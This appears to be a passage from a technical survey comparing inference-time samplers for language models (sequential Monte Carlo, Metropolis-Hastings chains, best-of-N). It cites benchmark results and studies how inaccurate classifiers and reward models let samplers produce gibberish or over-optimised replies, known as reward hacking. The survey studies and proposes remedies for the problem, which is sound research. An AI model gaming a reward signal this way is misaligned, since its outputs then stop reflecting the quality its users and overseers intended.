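Azizi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about best-of-N. Sequential Monte Carlo with 64 particles beat best-of-64 in all six of their comparisons, across two models and three tests. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 76.1 per cent and best-of-64 scored 71.4 per cent. Draft quality probably explains much of the disagreement, because best-of-N is a much stronger competitor when its drafts are already good. Azizi and colleagues drew their drafts at the normal temperature, at which this model solves only 49.6 per cent of the problems. He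 and colleagues used a temperature of 0.25 by default, at which it solves 68.5 per cent.

In their test of variety, with 16 answers per problem, sequential Monte Carlo and the Metropolis-Hastings chain both solved about 98 per cent of the problems at least once, compared with about 90 per cent for a model trained with reinforcement learning. These results also appear to differ from those of He and colleagues, but He and colleagues took all the answers from one run, whereas here each answer came from a separate run with its own 64 particles. Independent runs avoid the near-copies but require many more drafts.

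Sequential Monte Carlo's clearest advantage over the chain is a shorter wait. On MATH500, it took 1.5 times as long as ordinary generation, while the chain took 18 times as long. Sequential Monte Carlo is faster because the graphics processor extends all 64 texts together. The processor still does the work of writing 64 texts, so the advantage shrinks on hardware that is already busy.

The results in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* are less favourable to sequential Monte Carlo. These are its scores for Qwen3-8B, a stronger model:

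| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 83.9% | 55.8% | 72.7% |
| Metropolis-Hastings chain | 82.2% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 84.1% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Replica exchange | 88.0% | 60.1% | 78.3% |

Sequential Monte Carlo did worse than ordinary generation on the AIME problems, and did so again with the smaller Qwen3-4B. This may be because hard problems need long solutions, which give resampling more chances to discard the right approach early.

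Replica exchange used more computation than the standard chain in this table, but a single chain that generated as many tokens reached only 85.6 per cent on MATH500 and 75.3 per cent on AIME. Running the same set of chains without swaps and keeping the most probable answer gave 86.0 and 76.7 per cent. The swaps therefore seem to help, although the two AIME competitions together have only 60 problems, so a gap of two or three points is one or two problems. Storing the model's keys and values took 3.7 times as much memory for four chains as for one.

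None of these scores directly measures how closely a sampler follows its target. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared eight ways of generating text, including best-of-N and sequential Monte Carlo, on six sets of questions. Settings that produced more probable answers didn't reliably produce more correct ones. The model's probability was also a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question was right. A sampler could therefore follow a power target more closely and still give worse answers.

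### When true samples matter

When the goal is a single good answer, matching the exact target distribution is often unimportant. He et al. say this and recommend best-of-N as a simple alternative. Best-of-N is also easy to run through an interface that returns only text, provided the score comes from elsewhere.

Some goals, however, apply to a set of texts, such as having half of the biographies be about women. Picking the single best text can't meet such a goal. Each biography is about either a man or a woman, so a score for individual texts can't express the balance. If the score favours women, best-of-N with many drafts will select almost only biographies of women. A faithful sampler can produce the right shares because its target distribution specifies them.

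Probability estimates need correct proportions for the same reason. We can't estimate how often a model writes toxic stories by counting them in best-of-N outputs, because the selection changes their frequency. We can estimate this probability from the acceptance rate in rejection sampling, or from the average weights in importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo. Near-copies don't bias the estimate, but they can make it vary greatly from run to run.

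Samples can also show how uncertain a model is about its answer. If 60 per cent of them end in one answer and 40 per cent in another, the model is less certain than if 99 per cent agree. Path collapse can make a model look far more certain than it is, because copies of the same reasoning add almost no information to this count. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) instead estimates uncertainty from the weights in sequential Monte Carlo for the power target. The average weights estimate Σ p(x)^α, and the logarithm of this sum divided by 1 − α is the Rényi entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over whole texts.

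The choice of target affects these answers too. Wang and colleagues give an example in which three lines of reasoning lead to answer A, each with probability 0.2, and one leads to answer B with probability 0.4. The model gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Squaring the probability of each complete text gives A a total weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 and B a weight of 0.16, so exact samples from this power target produce B more often. They avoid this reversal by sharpening the reasoning only mildly, then adding up the support for each answer and sharpening the totals. Their method had the highest average accuracy in all 12 combinations of three models and four tests.

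## What an inaccurate energy does to the text

A sampler that draws accurately from its target distribution reproduces any faults in the energy that defines it. More steps or better proposals reduce the sampling error, which is the difference between the samples and the target, but not the energy error, which is the difference between the target and what the user wanted.

A proof that a sampler is faithful shows that its output is close to the distribution the energy defines, not that the text has the property the energy is meant to represent. If the output is within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the target, the share of any kind of text in the output is within 2 percentage points of its share in the target. So if the target gives 60 per cent of its probability to gibberish that the classifier rates as cheerful, at least 58 per cent of the samples will be gibberish.

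### How a bad text gets a low energy

A sentiment classifier is trained on a limited set of texts, such as real restaurant reviews. Its scores for texts unlike any of these are largely accidental, and there are far more such texts than sensible reviews, so some of them score close to 1. These errors do little harm in ordinary generation because the language model almost never generates such texts, but a sampler that favours high scores can make them common.

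Suppose 20 per cent of a model's reviews are cheerful and score 0.9 on a classifier, and almost all the others score 0.1. One text in 100,000 is a meaningless string of praise that scores 0.999. With a weight of 1 on the classifier, one sample in 26,000 is meaningless praise. With a weight of 10 it is one in 7,000, and with a weight of 100 it is 63 per cent of samples. Raising the scores to the hundredth power magnifies the small difference between 0.9 and 0.999 so much that it outweighs the far higher probability the model gives to ordinary reviews.

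A better search can also make the text worse. When the energy wrongly favors meaningless strings, a slowly mixing chain that starts from a normal review may never reach one, so the fault stays hidden. Improving the proposals brings the chain closer to its target distribution, which makes it produce more gibberish.

### What a second classifier found

Mireshghallah and colleagues used a weight of 100 on the classifier when they revised sentences. (Their fluency term is a sum of raw BERT scores, so the effect of this weight differs from that in the example.) They checked the results with a second classifier that was not part of the energy. These are the success rates for writing from a prompt with a given sentiment:

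| Length in tokens | Mix and Match: classifier in the energy | Mix and Match: outside classifier | PPLM: classifier in Mix and Match's energy | PPLM: outside classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.3% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 65.9% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| 50 | 93.8% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 60.7% |

The two classifiers differ by 25 to 30 points on Mix and Match's texts. They also differ by 13 to 17 points on the texts of PPLM, which uses its own classifier, so that much of the gap is probably ordinary disagreement. Both classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews, while prompts such as "the lake" lead to other kinds of text. The remaining 12 to 16 points are a rough estimate of how much Mix and Match gained by sampling texts that exploit one classifier's errors.

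The gap was smaller for revised Yelp sentences, which resembled the classifiers' training data. When the energy gave more weight to its classifier relative to closeness to the original sentence, the success rate was 97.5 per cent on that classifier and 90.0 per cent on the external one. Human rewrites scored 83.7 and 85.6 per cent. The sampler may score higher than people on both classifiers just because it produces more of the wording that classifiers associate with each sentiment.

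An outside classifier can share the weakness of the one in the energy. The classifier-only energy produced near-gibberish that scored 99.0 per cent on its own classifier and 84.5 per cent on the outside one, where the human rewrites scored about the same. Only the very high perplexity showed that the text was poor.

For formality, the outside classifier failed in a different way. It called nearly everything informal, so it was right about 100 per cent of the informal human references but only 9.4 per cent of the formal ones. The classifier in the energy agreed with the intended style of 83 per cent of the references. The low outside scores for sentences rewritten to be formal therefore can't show how much the sampler exploited its own classifier. An outside evaluator needs its own test on texts with known labels. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*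 names this same formality classifier in a footnote as its judge of fluency. This is probably a slip, but if not, the published fluency scores didn't measure fluency.

In the agency task, two measures of the same property often disagreed. When only the classifier controlled agency, 96.5 per cent of the revised sentences satisfied the classifier and 69.0 per cent satisfied the verb list. When only the count of listed verbs controlled it, 23.1 per cent satisfied the classifier and 86.0 per cent satisfied the verb list. With both terms, the figures were 90.2 and 89.4 per cent, but the number of changed tokens per sentence rose from 1.4 to 2.5.

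Fluency scores also depend on which model computes them, since GPT-2 and BERT each gave better scores to text from its own kind of system. For 12-token texts, the GPT-2 perplexity was 264 for Mix and Match and 113 for PPLM (lower is better), although human raters usually preferred Mix and Match. BERT's energy scores were better for Mix and Match at every length, including 50 tokens, where the raters were almost evenly split.

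### Hand-set weights and poor calibration

Mireshghallah and colleagues describe choosing the weights as simple. A user raises the classifier's weight if too few sentences change sentiment, or the weight on closeness to the original if the sentences change too much. This finds a workable compromise for a given task, but it doesn't measure how reliable the classifier is.

The block sampler's weights were chosen so that its two energy terms had about the same average size on the Shakespeare test set. This rule is arbitrary because adding a constant to one term changes its average size, and so the chosen weight, even though the constant itself has no effect on the target distribution. The rule also failed for making sentences formal, where the classifier's weight had to be doubled from 20 to 40 because too few sentences changed. The paper lists accurate energies as a requirement of the method,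 but even with suitable classifiers, the user still has to tune the weights.

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) chose the weight on a reward model so that its Metropolis-Hastings chain accepted about half its proposals. This keeps the chain moving, but an unreliable reward model can produce that acceptance rate as easily as a reliable one.

Calibration is a more direct way to make the scores meaningful. A classifier is calibrated if, among the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.8, 80 per cent really have the attribute. Suppose text C in the earlier three-text example should have scored 0.70 instead of 0.95. Correcting the score lowers C's share of the target from 12 to 9 per cent with a weight of 1, but from 98 to 67 per cent with a weight of 10. Large weights therefore magnify calibration errors. They also mean that the target can no longer be interpreted as a Bayesian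 posterior, even if the classifier is calibrated.

The usual correction fits a curve that converts the classifier's scores to observed frequencies. It leaves the language model frozen but requires labelled texts, preferably from the steered model, because a curve fitted to human reviews may be wrong for the sampler's output. If the curve always rises with the score, it doesn't change the order of the texts, so best-of-N still picks the same text, even if that text is meaningless.

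### Over-optimised reward models in 2025 and 2026

Work on larger models mostly replaces the attribute classifier with a reward model, which scores replies for helpfulness or correctness. The reward model's errors are easy to study in Best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. That score is likely to be an overestimate, and drawing more replies gives more chances of finding a large overestimate. Researchers call the resulting decline in quality over-optimisation or reward hacking.

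Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, varying N from 1 to 512. Their remedy trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary replies. The network predicts poorly on unusual replies, so its prediction error serves as a penalty, subtracted from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

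| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward model added less than one point to what the penalty achieved alone. On the other two tests, adding it made the results worse. In one laundry problem, the reply with the highest reward out of 1,000 was long and answered 50 instead of 100, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. That reply also ignored the requested answer format, and the penalty tends to favour replies that follow the format. Formatting may explain much of the decline to 1.7 per cent, because that score is extremely low for a test with many multiple-choice questions.

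A reward model can have a small average error and still fail in this way. Suppose its root-mean-square error over ordinary replies is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the error is in 1 per cent of the replies, the error there is 0.5, and those may be exactly the replies that steering selects. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that no choice of sampler can avoid. For any method that relies on the frozen model and an imperfect reward model, there are cases where the true reward falls short of a better distribution's by at least

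¼ · √C · ε.

Here ε is the root-mean-square error over the model's own replies. C measures how far the better distribution is from the model. It equals 100 if that distribution is the model restricted to 1 per cent of its replies. With ε = 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.125.

The quality of the reward model often mattered more than the method that used it. With 8,192 replies per question from Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 per cent relative to the unguided model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, it raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent.

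### When more weight stops helping

Consider a target proportional to p(x) · exp(a · R(x)), where R is the reward model's score and t(x) is the true quality. As the weight a increases, the average true quality changes at the rate

Cov(t, R),

the covariance of true quality and score among texts from the current target. More weight helps only while the higher-scoring texts in the current samples are also better on average. A reward model may pass this test on the frozen model's ordinary output and fail it after steering.

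*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition of this kind to find the best setting. It also states a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger, for both best-of-N and exponential targets. This is correct if true quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, but the theorem as printed allows any relationship between quality and score. For example, if the only good replies are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and those in the top 0.1 per cent, best-of-N returns a good reply 61 per cent of the time at N = 3, 5 per cent at N = 45 and 99 per cent at N = 5,000. A decline after a peak therefore doesn't prove that the peak was the best setting.

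Their remedy draws one of the N replies with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, as in importance resampling, instead of always taking the reply with the highest reward. In a test with an artificial fault in the top 5 per cent of the scores, the best weight on the reward raised the true reward by about 10 per cent over best-of-N, with the gain starting at around 50 replies. Finding that weight requires true scores for a sample of replies, for example from people or a more expensive model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a modest gain from the same idea in robot control. With 75 candidate actions and one type of error in the predicted movements, safe completion rose from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent.

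Huang and colleagues replace the exponential factor with

max(0, (R(x) − c)/β),

where β sets the strength and c makes the probabilities add up to one. High scores then raise a reply's probability in a straight line instead of exponentially, so one large overestimate has less influence. With the right β, this target reaches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. The exponential target, which most of the methods for frozen models use, can fail to do so at any weight. In the test where best-of-N had lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6 per cent, the new target raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the two best reward models, however, it did slightly worse than best-of-N on GSM8K, by less than the margin of error.

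### A fixed target and a growing N

When the energy is inaccurate, a Metropolis-Hastings chain has the advantage over best-of-N that running it for longer only brings it closer to the target the user chose. The weight on the reward stays the same, whereas increasing N also strengthens the optimisation. Faria and Smith calculate that, if the rewards of the model's replies follow a normal distribution, going from 16 to 1,024 replies has roughly the same effect as doubling that weight.

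They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with 1,024 replies per question, using the proposal from QUEST, which regenerates the end of a reply. From the chain's replies they chose the most common answer, or the reply most similar to the others if there was no single answer to count. The average score over five tests was 67.1 per cent, compared with 53.5 for best-of-N. But best-of-N returns one reply instead of combining many, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chain.

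Voting among independent replies without a reward model scored 62.3 per cent. Weighting those votes by the exponential of the reward lowered the score to 59.2. The weighted vote has the same target as the chain and would agree with it given enough replies, so the gap of about 8 points between them must come largely from sampling error in one or both. Most of the gap came from IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, where the weighted vote scored only 49.5 per cent. On the other four tests, the chain averaged 65.0 per cent, the weighted vote 61.6 and the plain vote 59.7, so the reward model did contain useful information.

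The chain still depends on the reward model. On GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school math problems with changed numbers and redundant clauses, the chain only matched the plain vote, even with plenty of computation.

### Several classifiers and residual energies

An ensemble uses several classifiers instead of one. If their energies are added, a meaningless text gets a low total only if all of them score it well. This works best when the classifiers make different mistakes, but two classifiers trained on the same Yelp reviews may well make the same ones, as the results for near-gibberish suggest. Ensembles leave the language model frozen, but each additional classifier has to run on every proposed text. Khalaf and colleagues note that earlier work on ensembles had mixed success.

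*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* addresses faults in the fluency term. It trains a classifier to distinguish human text from the frozen model's own text and uses the result as an extra energy E. The classifier's probability that a text is human is 1/(1 + exp(E(x))). If it sees equal amounts of both kinds of text, the ideal answer is p_human(x)/(p_human(x) + p(x)), where p is the language model. Setting the two equal gives

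exp(−E(x)) = p_human(x)/p(x).

Multiplying the model's probability by this factor gives the distribution of human text. For example, a text the classifier rates as 80 per cent likely to be human becomes four times as probable. With an ideal classifier, a weight of 1 is exactly right and the normalising constant is 1.

In experiments on books and news, the extra energy lowered perplexity, and human raters preferred the resulting text. The language model stays frozen, but the method requires training a second network and generating many texts to train it on (128 continuations of each opening for the books). The energy corrects only general differences between the model's text and human writing, and adds no information about whether a review is cheerful.

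Earlier work cited in the paper found that such classifiers are not robust to random changes in the text, which makes the choice of sampler important. The paper draws complete continuations from the language model and resamples them by energy, so the classifier scores the kind of text it was trained on. A chain that changes one token at a time would visit many texts that neither people nor the model would write, and the classifier's scores for those may be meaningless.

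### Weights fitted to wanted averages

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* lets the user specify target averages instead of setting weights by hand, for example that half of all biographies should be about women. The method draws a sample of texts from the frozen model, gives each text x a weight of exp(λφ(x)), and adjusts λ until the weighted average of φ reaches the target. In this example, φ(x) is 1 if a detector classifies the biography as being about a woman and 0 otherwise. If 10 per cent of the model's biographies qualify, those texts need nine times their original weight to make up half the total, so λ is log 9, or about 2.2. When the weights meet the target averages exactly, the resulting distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model of any distribution that meets them.

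Fitting λ leaves the model frozen. The paper then trains a new model to approximate the target, on the grounds that Metropolis-Hastings can be very slow and its convergence is hard to check. One could instead keep the model frozen and use the fitted energy with any of the samplers described earlier. The fit is also approximate, since the procedure stops when the squared error is below 0.01, so a single share could be wrong by almost 10 percentage points.

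The detector's errors also affect the fitted weight. Suppose the user wants half the biographies to be about women, and the detector marks every biography of a woman, but a quarter of the biographies it marks are about men. After fitting, exactly half the texts are marked, as the constraint requires, but only 37.5 per cent are about women.

### Reducing toxic output

Liu et al. and Kumar et al. also used automatic scorers to measure their reductions in toxicity, and human readers might have counted the toxic texts differently.

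An inaccurate energy does less harm when steering away from a rare property than when steering towards one. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's replies are toxic, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless replies. Discarding every flagged reply lowers the toxic share to 0.1 per cent. If a safety tester uses the same classifier to collect toxic replies, only 31 per cent of the flagged ones are toxic. The toxic replies that the classifier misses are a tiny share of the 97 per cent that the filter keeps, whereas the harmless replies it wrongly flags make up most of the 3 per cent that the tester keeps.

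The filter gives less protection when the prompts are hostile. If half of the replies are toxic before filtering, 9 per cent of those that remain are toxic, with the same classifier accuracy. An exact sampler for this hard constraint would also produce 9 per cent toxic replies, even though every reply would satisfy the constraint as written.
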